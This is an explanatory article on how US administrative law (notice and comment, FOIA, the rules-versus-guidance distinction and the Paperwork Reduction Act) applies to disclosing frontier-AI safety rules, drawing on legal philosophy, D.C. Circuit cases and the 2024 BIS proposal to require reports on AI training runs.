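# Public comment and transparency requirements for AI safety rules

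## What it means to disclose a safety rule

The United States government has a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before their release. In October 2026, the government refused to give the framework's text to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

Whether a government may hold people to rules they cannot read is an old question. The plebeians of early Rome fought over it, and it came up again in the United States in the 1930s, when executive agencies issued so many binding regulations that lawyers struggled to keep track. *Government in Ignorance of the Law*, a plea in the Harvard Law Review for better publication of regulations, opens by remarking that not even tyrants had punished people for disobeying orders hidden from them. Congress set up the Federal Register,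 the government's daily gazette, in 1935, then passed a general law on how agencies make rules in 1946 and one on access to government records in 1966.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has revived the question of what it means to disclose a safety rule. The question is awkward because so many different bodies now write the rules. A safety rule here is any standard that governs how developers test, release or control a frontier model. It may be a statute, an agency regulation, guidance, a voluntary government framework, an order to one firm or a company's own policy. A legislature debates a statute in public by default, but an order to one firm may have no public stage unless somebody adds one.

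### What there is to disclose

Suppose a regulator requires developers to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for its skill at breaking into computer networks, and to hold back the models that do too well. Somebody who asks to see "the rule" could want any of four things:

1. The text of the rule: the duty, who owes it, and what follows from a breach.
2. The threshold that brings a model under the rule, in this case the amount of computation.
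3. The evidence and reasons behind it: why network attacks, why this amount, and under what legal power.
4. The results of applying it: which models went through the test, how they scored, and which ones the regulator held back.

A government can publish any of these without the others. The White House published President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in June of that year. The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can learn from the order that there is a threshold, but has to approach the government to find out whether its own model meets it, because the order doesn't say where the threshold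 is.

Different people need different information about a safety rule. A developer needs the text and the threshold to comply with it, a court needs the reasons to review it, and a researcher needs the test results to judge whether the test works. A general demand for "transparency" is therefore hard to grant or refuse sensibly until somebody specifies which of these needs it is meant to meet.

Disclosure also differs in timing and audience. Delayed disclosure means publishing a rule after adopting or applying it, as when an agency starts holding back models in March and publishes its criteria in June. Late disclosure means publishing a rule before it applies but too close to the comment or compliance deadline to be useful, as when a long technical code comes out three weeks before developers must follow it. Restricted disclosure means sharing a rule only with selected recipients or leaving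 out material parts. According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed its framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details.

Late disclosure is the failure most easily mistaken for real disclosure, because the document is public. In *Of Promulgation of the Laws*, the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham argued that printing a law, or reading it out in the street to the sound of a trumpet, could have "more of the appearance than the reality of promulgation". He cared whether the people under the law could keep it in mind and look it up when in doubt.

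Delaying or restricting disclosure is not always a fault, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that freedom-of-information systems do both on purpose. Declassification delays disclosure until a secret is no longer sensitive, and some records are open only to certain kinds of reader. The usual grounds include defence, privacy and trade secrets. Whether they hold for a given safety rule depends on which of the four parts the government is withholding.

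### Notice and comment, and FOIA

In the United States, notice and comment is the ordinary way to disclose a rule before it becomes final. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), an agency that wants to make a legislative rule, one that legally binds the public, first publishes the proposal. It then takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The steps come in this order so that outsiders can see the text and at least some of the reasons while the agency can still change the rule. The APA does not require comment on guidance, which is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or intends to act, or on rules about grants, benefits and public contracts. It does not cover a company's own policy at all.

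Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. To withhold the text of its AI framework, the government invoked Exemption 1, which protects classified national-security information; Exemption 3, which protects information that another statute makes confidential; and Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberation and legal advice. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate out. In a lawsuit, the agency commonly supplies a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Sometimes an agency will not confirm whether a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. FOIA can force the release of a rule that nobody meant to publish, but it is slow. Protect Democracy filed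 its request on 7 August 2026 and received the refusal twelve weeks later. A successful requester receives the document but gains no right to comment on the rule before it takes effect.

### Legitimacy and oversight

People who object to an undisclosed rule often say that it lacks legitimacy, which can mean two different things. A rule has normative legitimacy if it has a rightful claim to be followed, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has such a claim. An example in the Stanford entry, drawn from the philosopher David Luban, shows how far the two can differ. In it, the courts' real aim is peace, and they keep the peace best when everyone believes their aim is justice. Their perceived legitimacy would be high, but only as long as nobody discovered their real aim. Similarly, a survey that found the public content with a secret testing regime would be good evidence of perceived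 legitimacy, but it wouldn't show whether the regime deserved the public's trust.

Oversight is the ability of courts, legislatures, auditors, researchers and the press to check how a rule was made and applied. It is distinct from public acceptance of the rule. A ban on a feared class of model might be very popular even if nobody outside the agency could find out how officials were applying it. A testing fee might survive a full comment period, a court challenge and an audit, and still be resented by every developer who pays it. Oversight also doesn't always require publicity. A legislative committee can examine a classified threshold in closed session, which provides some check on the officials who set it but doesn't help a developer work out what it must do.

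### The case for publicity

The best-known argument that unpublished rules fail as law comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes a king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, one of which is keeping his rules from the people under them. Fuller held that a total failure in any of the eight produces no legal system at all, rather than a bad one. *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of Pomona College notes for a philosophy course, quotes his reason, which is that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule hidden from him. The notes summarize the argument this way: a state has real laws only if its subjects have a moral duty to obey them, Rex's subjects have no such duty, and so Rex has no real laws.

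The notes then reject the first premise, because an immoral law that nobody has a duty to obey is still a law. They add that a criminal boss would also need to make his orders known to his henchmen, so publicity may be a condition of giving effective orders and have little to do with morality. Both objections seem fair, but they concern what counts as law, and Fuller's argument depends on that less than he thought. Nobody can follow a rule they had no means of knowing, and it's hard to see how a regulator could fairly blame them for breaking it. *Promulgation and the law* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion without Fuller's premise about obligation, arguing that laws are by their nature things that people can know.

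Fuller also lists retroactive rules among the ways lawmaking can fail. Delayed disclosure has much the same effect, because a developer who learns in June what criteria applied in March cannot go back and meet them.

Six years earlier, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) had discussed reports that the Nazi government legalised killings in the concentration camps by secret enactment. He wrote that there could be "no greater legal monstrosity than a secret statute". In modern states, he thought, secret law mostly takes the form of unpublished administrative directions, which officials issue in good faith as internal housekeeping although they may seriously affect citizens' rights. He also saw that unpublished instructions could destroy a published law by changing how officials read it. A safety rule with a public text and a secret threshold has the same weakness, because officials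 could change which companies it covers by moving the threshold, and readers of the text would not know.

According to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, Fuller made an exception for enactments that do not regulate citizens' behaviour, which he accepted a legislature might keep secret. His example was research into a new weapon. The article reads him as confining even that exception to something like an emergency. Whether it could cover a voluntary review of AI models therefore depends largely on whether the review regulates anybody's behaviour. Trump's order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) contends that the executive branch is in practice choosing which companies can release their products. If that is accurate, Fuller's exception does not cover the framework.

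Immanuel Kant proposed a hypothetical test of disclosure in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if making the principle behind it public would defeat its purpose. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex any small neighbour that separates parts of its territory. If it announced this principle, the small states would unite against it, and Kant took this as a sign that the principle is unjust. Passing the test does not prove that an action is just, because Kant meant it only to detect wrongs.

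The Stanford entry raises two difficulties with Kant's publicity test. First, police who announce the date of a raid on the mafia will catch no one, yet the raid isn't unjust. The principle behind the raid passes if it is stated more generally ("the police may surprise criminals"), but so do many bad policies, and Kant gave no rule for choosing the level of generality. Second, a state that fears no resistance can announce almost anything without defeating its own purpose. Luban suggests that when publicity would frustrate a principle's purpose, this should count against the principle only if the frustration arises at least partly from morally justifiable grounds.

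With that amendment, the test helps distinguish acceptable from unacceptable secrecy about safety rules. A government can openly say that it keeps certain test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models to the test. It could hardly admit to keeping its approval criteria secret to favour some companies, since the companies losing out would have good grounds to resist. Secrecy about a detail can therefore pass the test if the government discloses that it is keeping the secret and explains why. The Stanford entry defends Glomar responses on roughly this basis, provided that the permissible grounds for secrecy are open to public debate and their use is subject to procedural checks.

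The political philosopher John Rawls wanted principles of justice to work as a public standard. People must be able to know what the principles demand of them, know that others know it too, and verify, at least in the aggregate, whether others comply. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, so his standard applies to safety rules only by analogy, but the analogy is close. People need a rule's text and threshold to know what it demands, and they need the test results to verify compliance. Rawls's separate doctrine of public reason holds that those who exercise political power should justify it by reasons that all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. This doctrine is relevant to disclosing the evidence and reasons behind a rule.

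Some arguments for Rawls's view concern normative legitimacy, and others concern perceived legitimacy. One argument, about what governments owe people, is that citizens have a weighty interest in understanding and endorsing the constraints they live under. Critics reply that this interest isn't weighty enough to justify Rawls's view. Another argument is that people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just, which makes those institutions last. This is a psychological claim that could turn out to be false.

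### The case for secrecy

The case for publicity does not make it an absolute duty. *Publicity and the Rule of Law* defends publicity, but only with *pro tanto* reasons, which stronger reasons can outweigh.

Security is the most obvious possible reason to keep a safety rule secret. Published details of how a government measures offensive cyber skill might show an attacker what to look for in a model, or show a rival state what the government can and cannot detect. The Semafor column that criticised the framework's secrecy as bad for public confidence also granted that a government would want to keep a head start on such capabilities private. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of a related danger, that sensitive model details and threat data gathered in federal systems become a target for hackers. That is a reason to protect what companies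 submit, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the text of the rule under which they submit it. A White House spokesperson went further in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, saying that the government need not broadcast material merely because it is unclassified. This argument rests on official discretion rather than security, and would cover any document an official preferred not to release.

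The need for speed is a stronger objection, at least to requiring public comment before a rule takes effect. Trump gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework, and a comment period commonly takes 30 to 60 days, not counting the time needed to read and answer the comments. If new models bring new dangers every few months, a rule that takes a year may come too late for the danger it was written to address. But speed is no reason to keep the rule unpublished afterwards, since putting a finished text online takes almost no time.

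There is also a case for letting officials discuss drafts in private. In a study of central banks described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that expert advisers with career concerns were less likely to dissent when their deliberations were public. Officials who expect requests for their papers may also stop writing things down. For constitution-making, the political theorist Jon Elster proposed combining private committee discussions with public debate in an assembly, so that any deal has to withstand public scrutiny. Notice and comment already resembles this, because the agency drafts in private and then has to defend the draft in public.

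The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this doctrine was itself best kept secret. He worried that the public would misapply a complicated rule with exceptions. That worry doesn't fit frontier AI well, because the companies subject to a safety rule employ specialists to read it. Keeping the rule secret would also leave nobody outside able to notice a mistake.

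Evidence could help resolve most of these disputes if it concerns the right part of the rule. The security claim would be stronger if attackers had used a published threshold or test method, but a leak of model weights would not be evidence that publishing a rule's text is dangerous. The claim about speed needs cases where harm occurred during a comment period and an earlier rule would have prevented it. The case for disclosure and comment would be stronger if comments had led an agency to correct a real error, if outsiders had caught officials misapplying a published rule, or if people had accepted an unwelcome decision more readily because they had seen the reasons or had a say. This last kind of evidence would concern only perceived legitimacy. Evidence for openness is also easier to gather, because any researcher can read comment files and final rules, while the officials who keep the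 secrets hold most of the record of what secrecy prevented.

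## Working out which procedure a rule requires

Whether an agency must take comments on an AI safety rule depends on the document's legal category and little on its importance. A regulation that adds one line to a reporting form normally needs a comment period, but an executive order that changes how every large developer releases its models doesn't. Under American law, the category depends on who issued the document, whether it lays down a rule or settles one party's case, whether it binds anybody, and whether it is exempt from the usual procedure. Most of the answers to these questions come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the challenges to national regulations. Its leading cases concern mines, smokestack emissions and mouldy corn, so anyone applying them to AI has to argue by analogy.

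### Who issued the document

The APA binds agencies, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency. Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of how the Commerce Department counted military personnel overseas. The Court found nothing it could review under the APA, because the department's count was only a step towards the President's own report to Congress. Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, the Court applied the same reasoning to officials whose work led up to a presidential decision on closing military bases.

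The law professor Kathryn Kovacs points out in *Constraining the Statutory President* that the President need not give notice or take public comment, even when his power comes entirely from a statute. He can therefore make by order a decision that would take an agency months of notice, comment and explanation. People can still challenge his order as unconstitutional, but not for failing to seek public comment.

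However, executive orders mostly direct agencies to act, and the APA does apply when an agency takes the final step itself. Under Executive Order 14409, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final determination that a model is covered. If the order had left that decision to the President, *Franklin* would probably have ruled out an APA claim. Whether a body counts as an agency can also depend on the statute, because each defines the term differently, as the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* explains. FOIA's definition is broader than the APA's and includes parts of the Executive Office of the President.

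### A rule, or an order to one firm

The APA defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect", so a document addressed to one company may technically be a rule. An order is the final outcome of any other matter, including licensing. A decision on one firm's facts usually counts as an order, and outsiders have no general right to comment on it. The firm gets whatever notice and hearing the relevant statute and the Constitution require.

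An agency can make general policy through such orders. Judge Robert Wilkins set out the doctrine in a concurrence in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020). Agencies have broad discretion to write a rule or decide cases one at a time, and each decision becomes a precedent that the agency must follow or give good reasons for abandoning. If a regulator orders one developer to hold back a model that scored above a certain level on a hacking test, other developers will read that score as a threshold, although the regulator never proposed one. The agency's duty to follow its precedents or justify abandoning them gives other developers some protection, but only if they can see the earlier order.

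A letter to one firm, such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026, is not necessarily an order. A court will hear an APA challenge only if the agency's action is "final", meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. *Sierra Club* describes a letter to an aviation company that met this test because the company had to conform or risk civil and criminal penalties. The opinion also cites a dispute over warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which failed the test because they did not compel anyone to act. Whether an AI developer can challenge a letter in court could therefore depend on the letter's wording and the legal authority behind it.

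### Legislative rule or guidance

The classic definitions come from a manual the Attorney General issued in 1947, a year after the APA became law. An agency issues legislative rules under power that Congress gave it. Guidance consists of interpretive rules, which explain a statute or regulation, and policy statements, which set out how the agency proposes to use its discretion.

The D.C. Circuit's *American Min. Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Admin* (1993) concerned a regulation that required mine operators to report certain lung diseases within ten days of their being "diagnosed". The agency later sent letters explaining that a chest X-ray above a certain point on a twelve-step scale counted as a diagnosis. The mine operators' association said the letters made new law without public comment. The court disagreed, because the duty to report already existed and the letters only explained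 what "diagnosed" meant.

The court asked four questions, and a yes to any of them makes the rule legislative:

1. Without the rule, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcing the duty?
2. Did the agency publish the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations?
3. Did the agency explicitly invoke its general power to make law?
4. Does the rule effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

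The first question matters most for AI. If a statute already required developers to report "serious incidents", an agency could probably announce, without seeking public comment, that a model copying itself to an outside server counts as one. If the statute instead required the agency to set a computing threshold, and nobody had a duty until it did, the threshold would have to be a legislative rule.

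Rules that set a number are particularly hard to classify. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago considered a regulation that required animal enclosures to be suitably strong. An internal memorandum had added a requirement for an eight-foot perimeter fence around dangerous animals. The court held that the agency needed notice and comment, because the eight-foot figure could not be derived from "suitably strong" by interpretation. The X-ray score in the mining case was also a number, but it came from an established medical scale and clarified the meaning of a medical term. A figure for training computation looks more like the fence height, because someone has to choose it from a range of defensible figures. Comments are most useful for that kind of choice.

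With policy statements, the problem is that an agency may describe its plans as tentative and then treat them as settled. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit examined the FDA's "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in corn. The FDA said the level only guided its enforcement. The court found that the FDA had bound itself to the level, partly because it expected producers to obtain exceptions before exceeding it, and held that the agency had to use notice and comment.

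The D.C. Circuit took this reasoning further in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had posted 19 pages of guidance telling state officials to check whether existing air-pollution standards required enough monitoring, and to add more through individual permits if they didn't. The last paragraph said the document was intended solely as guidance. The court called this disclaimer boilerplate that EPA had attached to all its guidance since 1991, and said the rest of the document read like a command. It held that guidance is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads people to believe that their permits will fail unless they comply. The court set the guidance aside because EPA had in effect amended a regulation without following the required procedure.

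Guidance that doesn't require public comment may still have to be published. As both the mining and the power-company opinions note, the APA requires agencies to publish interpretations of general applicability in the Federal Register and to make the policy statements they adopt available to the public. An agency that wants to keep such guidance secret therefore needs a separate ground for doing so, even if it didn't have to take comment.

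### Exemptions by subject

Section 553(a)(1) of the APA exempts even a plainly legislative rule from notice and comment "to the extent that" it involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. The quoted words limit the exemption to the part of the rule that involves the function. Courts have generally refused to accept a loose connection. In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), a federal appeals court held that a rule about civilian contractors guarding a nuclear weapons test site did not involve a military function. For foreign affairs, some courts ask whether public rulemaking would have definitely undesirable international consequences, and others ask whether the rule clearly and directly involves diplomacy.

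A rule about how the armed forces use an AI model would probably qualify as military, but a rule about when a private company may sell one looks closer to the guards' case, even if an intelligence agency does the testing. The government could argue that assessing a foreign adversary's likely use of a model is a defence function. There is no general formula for deciding how much of the rule that argument would cover.

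The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions, with narrow exceptions. A company that thinks an export rule on AI chips or model weights is arbitrary ordinarily cannot challenge it under the APA. It may still be able to claim that the rule is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's statutory power, but those claims are much harder to win.

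The export statute's exclusion does not cover section 552 of the APA, so FOIA and the requirement to publish rules in the Federal Register still apply, although another provision of the statute protects licence applications from disclosure. The President must also give two congressional committees advance notice of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain its purpose. By comparison, ATF's *Administrative procedures inapplicable*, a regulation of the federal firearms bureau, lists only the APA's sections on rulemaking and adjudication as inapplicable to the bureau's arms-control functions. Congress decides how broad an exclusion is in each statute, so working out which procedure applies starts with the law that gives the agency its power.

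### When an agency asks ten or more parties for information

The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995, can require public comment whether or not a document is a legislative rule. It applies when a federal agency asks ten or more people or companies identical questions, or imposes identical reporting or record-keeping requirements on them. The agency normally publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the plan to the White House Office of Management and Budget for approval and publishes a second notice, which gives the public another 30 days to comment. If the questions or requirements are part of a proposed regulation, the agency can use that regulation's comment period instead of the 60-day period.

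The Paperwork Reduction Act covers voluntary questionnaires, so an agency that asks a dozen AI developers the same questions about their safety tests may have to hold a public comment period. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but government regulations presume that a request to all or most of an industry meets the Act's threshold of ten respondents. The Act exempts intelligence activities, so it might not cover an NSA programme.

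Enforcement of the Act is weak. Nobody can punish a company for ignoring a covered request that lacks a valid approval number, and the company can raise that defence at any time. Courts have mostly treated the Act as a defence of this kind and have not let outsiders sue to force a comment period. The defence is of little use for a voluntary questionnaire, since ignoring one carries no penalty anyway.

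### What "voluntary" means in law

An agency cannot avoid notice and comment simply by calling a programme voluntary, because courts look at what happens to those who decline. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had listed about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces for comprehensive inspection before the end of 1999. An employer could get off the list and cut its chance of inspection by 70 to 90 percent by joining a "Cooperative Compliance Program", which required a safety programme that went beyond the law's requirements. More than 10,000 of the 12,000 employers OSHA invited accepted, according to *DOL defends partnership program in court*.

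OSHA argued that nobody faced a legal penalty for staying out. The court replied that an inspection could be as burdensome as a fine and that OSHA was deliberately using its power to inspect as leverage. It called the programme's voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures". The programme's extra demands also mattered, because a scheme that only let employers inspect themselves in OSHA's place might have counted as a procedural rule. The certainty of inspection mattered as well, and OSHA admitted that its plan left inspectors in the field no choice. The burden of inspection also gave employers standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue. The one dissenting judge thought the case belonged in a lower court first, but agreed with the majority on the merits.

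The high take-up proves little either way. Employers might join in those numbers because they liked the programme or because they dreaded the inspection.

In *Sierra Club*, by contrast, EPA had recommended pollution levels below which state officials could treat a new factory's contribution as too small to matter. The officials could use EPA's figures, develop their own or ignore the guidance. If they used EPA's figures, they still had to justify them in each permit. The D.C. Circuit held that the guidance had no direct legal consequences and dismissed the suit.

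Lawyers have predicted that the 2026 federal review framework will move towards the *Chamber of Commerce* side. Ropes & Gray argue that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected practice, and that companies that don't join may face informal pressure. A Lewis Brisbois commentary on Mondaq suggests that the risk of national-security scrutiny could make participation nearly mandatory. TechTarget says companies that depend on government contracts may find it hard to decline.

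A court would probably treat these pressures differently. If customers or competitors expect a federal review, the agency hasn't imposed anything. A policy of buying only reviewed models would be an official act, but the APA exempts public contracts from its comment requirement, so procurement law would determine whether the agency had to take comments. National-security scrutiny would most resemble OSHA's inspections if officials had told developers that refusing review would trigger it. A developer's private suspicion would be much weaker evidence. The best evidence would be a record of what officials said to a company that declined review and what they did next, but outsiders can hardly obtain that record while the framework and the correspondence are unpublished.

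### Why the line is disputed

Judges disagree about what "binding" means. In the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), a guidance document's wording was enough to make it binding, because on its face it purported to bind both applicants and the agency. *Appalachian Power* also considered how officials used a document. Judge Kenneth Starr, dissenting in part in the corn case, asked instead whether the document would have legal force in a later proceeding. He did not think the FDA's action level bound anyone, because the agency would still have had to prove in court that a particular shipment was adulterated. *Sierra Club* considers the document's legal effect, the agency's description of it and its use in practice, but gives the most weight to how much freedom officials keep. It does not resolve a possible tension between the cases that stress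 legal effect and those that stress practical burden.

In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), D.C. Circuit Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, called the inquiry into whether a document is a legislative rule or guidance "quite difficult and confused" and said that everyone should be able to classify one instantly. The court held that mining companies could not challenge EPA's water quality guidance until they were denied a permit. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit quoted law professor Ronald Levin's report that most commentators find the distinction incoherent.

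The doctrinal disagreement reflects a practical one. If courts demand comment for every influential document, agencies may stop explaining their plans and leave companies to guess. But agencies can use memoranda to set policy without comment if a disclaimer is enough to satisfy courts. Some scholars would end the inquiry by letting agencies skip comment whenever they like, provided the resulting document has no legal force in later enforcement. This would be simple to apply, but it does little for a company that complies to avoid a fight and so never faces enforcement.

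The narrower reading of "binding" is easier to defend when a later decision gives people another chance to sue. The Sierra Club could challenge individual factory permits, and the mining companies could challenge a refusal. A voluntary review of AI models may end without a permit or refusal, so if its threshold is too lax, people at risk from a dangerous model would have no later decision to contest. Courts sometimes let people in that position challenge guidance directly. The D.C. Circuit (2011) rejected EPA's objection that an environmental group lacked standing to challenge ozone guidance, and struck the guidance down as a legislative rule issued without comment. But that group could point to members who breathed the air in question. It would be harder to show a court who is likely to be harmed by an AI model that a secret test wrongly cleared.

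### Sorting five AI documents

The table applies these tests to five hypothetical documents, each issued by a federal agency. Except in the export row, it assumes that no special statute changes the answer.

| Document | Likely category | Procedure owed | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed regulation requiring developers to report safety tests | Legislative rule, once final | Notice and comment, plus Paperwork Reduction Act approval | Nobody while it is a proposal; afterwards, developers that must report, or outsiders who can show a concrete injury |
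| Interim final rule restricting exports of model weights | Legislative rule under the export-control statute | No APA comment; Federal Register publication and advance notice to two congressional committees | Nobody under the APA; an affected exporter might bring a constitutional claim or argue that the agency exceeded its power |
| Letter telling one firm to hold back a model | An order if it settles the firm's duties; otherwise a warning | No public comment; notice and any hearing that the statute or Constitution requires | The firm, if it must comply or risk a penalty; under export controls, only on the narrow grounds in the row above |
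| Voluntary framework for reviewing models before release | Guidance or a procedural rule if firms can freely decline; a legislative rule if refusal carries a certain and serious cost | None under the APA in the first case, though publication may be due; notice and comment in the second; possibly Paperwork Reduction Act approval in either | A developer that bears the cost of refusing; outsiders only with a concrete injury |
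| Technical standards document on how to test a model | Guidance, if no agency requires its use | No APA comment, though agencies often invite it | Usually nobody until an agency makes the standard compulsory or treats it as binding |

Outside export controls, an agency that wants to issue an interim final rule normally has to show good cause for skipping prior comment. The standards document can change category with no change to its text if a second agency writes a regulation requiring developers to follow it. That regulation needs notice and comment, and developers can object to the technical details then. They have reason to read the standard well before that point, because a regulator that has already chosen it may be reluctant to reconsider it.

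## Carrying out notice and comment on an AI safety rule

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed requiring American companies to report their largest AI training runs to the government. President Biden had ordered the reports in October 2023. The proposal never became a rule, but it got far enough to show the strengths and weaknesses of notice and comment for frontier AI.

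The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required a company to notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to within six months. The same duty would have applied to acquiring a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at its peak, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. BIS would then have sent the company questions, to be answered within 30 days, about its security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds.

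### Drafting and White House review

If a rule counts as significant, as the BIS proposal did, the agency's draft goes first to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations and circulates them to other agencies. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 normally allows 90 days for this review, and a rule usually goes through it twice, as a proposal and in final form.

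An agency can withdraw a rule at this stage without giving a public reason. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent OIRA a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026, and OIRA announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it. The draft dealt with exports of AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* says the entry disappeared from the regulatory tracking system without explanation. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, had to rely on people familiar with the draft to describe it, and cited a former official who thought the administration was divided.

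Outsiders can still follow the process in outline. Twice a year, the government publishes the Unified Agenda, which lists the rules agencies plan to issue. OIRA lists the rules it is reviewing and logs its meetings with outside groups about them. If the agency publishes the rule, the executive order requires it to identify the substantive changes it made during the review. Comparing the draft sent to OIRA with the published rule is the best way to see what the White House wanted.

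### The published proposal

The APA lets an agency publish either the text of its proposal or a description of the issues, but a description can be too vague to argue with. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* (2011), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia threw out a media-ownership rule partly because the commission had asked only broad questions in its formal notice. Its chairman revealed the plan later, in a newspaper article and a press release, and commenters had four weeks to respond.

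BIS did better than that, because it printed the full regulation with its numbers. But it didn't print the questions it would send to companies. It listed the topics, said the questions might go beyond them, and planned to give each company instructions after the company notified it. Answering those questions would have been most of the work for a developer, and the answers would have given the government most of its information about safety. Commenters therefore had to judge the rule without seeing its most important part. Readers can spot such gaps by looking for duties to supply information in whatever form the agency later prescribes.

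### The data behind the numbers

Outsiders can't comment usefully on a threshold unless they know how the agency chose it. The D.C. Circuit addressed this problem in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). EPA had limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into them. It relied partly on a test at a Pennsylvania plant, but released the details only in April 1972, four months after adopting the limit. An engineer who examined them for a cement company concluded that the plant had emitted about 0.404 pounds per ton, well over the limit, rather than the 0.202 that EPA had reported.

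EPA never responded to his analysis, so the court sent the case back for the agency to answer it. The court held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. The agency should normally release the information with the proposal, or as soon as it becomes available if a statutory deadline makes that impossible.

Disclosing part of a study can mislead more than disclosing none of it. The D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) concerned internet service over power lines, which can interfere with radio. The FCC said it had relied on its own field tests, but it released five staff studies only after adopting the rule, and blacked out parts of them. On one page, the heading "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines) was still legible. The court called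 this "hide and seek" and ordered the FCC to release the studies in full and take comments on them. ARRL, the radio amateurs' association that had sued, later quoted one unredacted study as finding "virtually no decay" in emissions 230 metres from the device feeding the signal into the line. ARRL had an interest in publicising the worst pages, but it was quoting the study directly, and the finding bore on how far interference would reach.

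Anyone can do a rough version of this check by listing the studies the agency cites, looking for each one in the docket (the public file for the rule), and comparing its posting date with the comment deadline.

The BIS proposal only partly supported its technical thresholds. BIS took the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order without explaining why that was the right number. It did cite a public count by the research organisation Epoch AI for its claim that the threshold exceeded all or virtually all models then in use, so readers could check that claim. BIS also raised the network speed for clusters from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300 without giving a reason.

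BIS had also sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, under a law that makes the answers confidential. The court in the radio case didn't have to decide what an agency should do when its evidence is a company's trade secret or a classified test, because the FCC had claimed no reason for secrecy beyond protecting its internal deliberations. BIS would have faced that question if it had chosen a threshold from the survey answers. Publishing only totals might not have helped much, because with at most 15 companies in the group, readers might have worked out whose results they were.

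### Time to comment

The APA sets no minimum comment period. Executive Order 12866 recommends at least 60 days in most cases, but BIS allowed 30, from 11 September to 11 October. BIS was acting under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for the military. That law replaces the APA's procedure with its own, which requires at least 30 days.

A short comment period is hardest on people who weren't expecting the proposal and have nobody on staff to respond to it. The large developers had known since the previous October that reporting requirements were coming, and BIS had already surveyed some companies. An academic who first heard of the proposal in mid-September had less than four weeks to comment.

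The advertised number of days can also overstate the time people have to comment. In *Portland Cement*, the 45-day comment period ended before the industry saw the test details. The Environmental Law Reporter (1982) summarises a Clean Air Act ruling that asking the agency to reconsider afterwards is not an adequate substitute for commenting on critical data beforehand. Counting the days from when the agency posted the last important document, as well as from when it published the proposal, gives a better measure of the time available.

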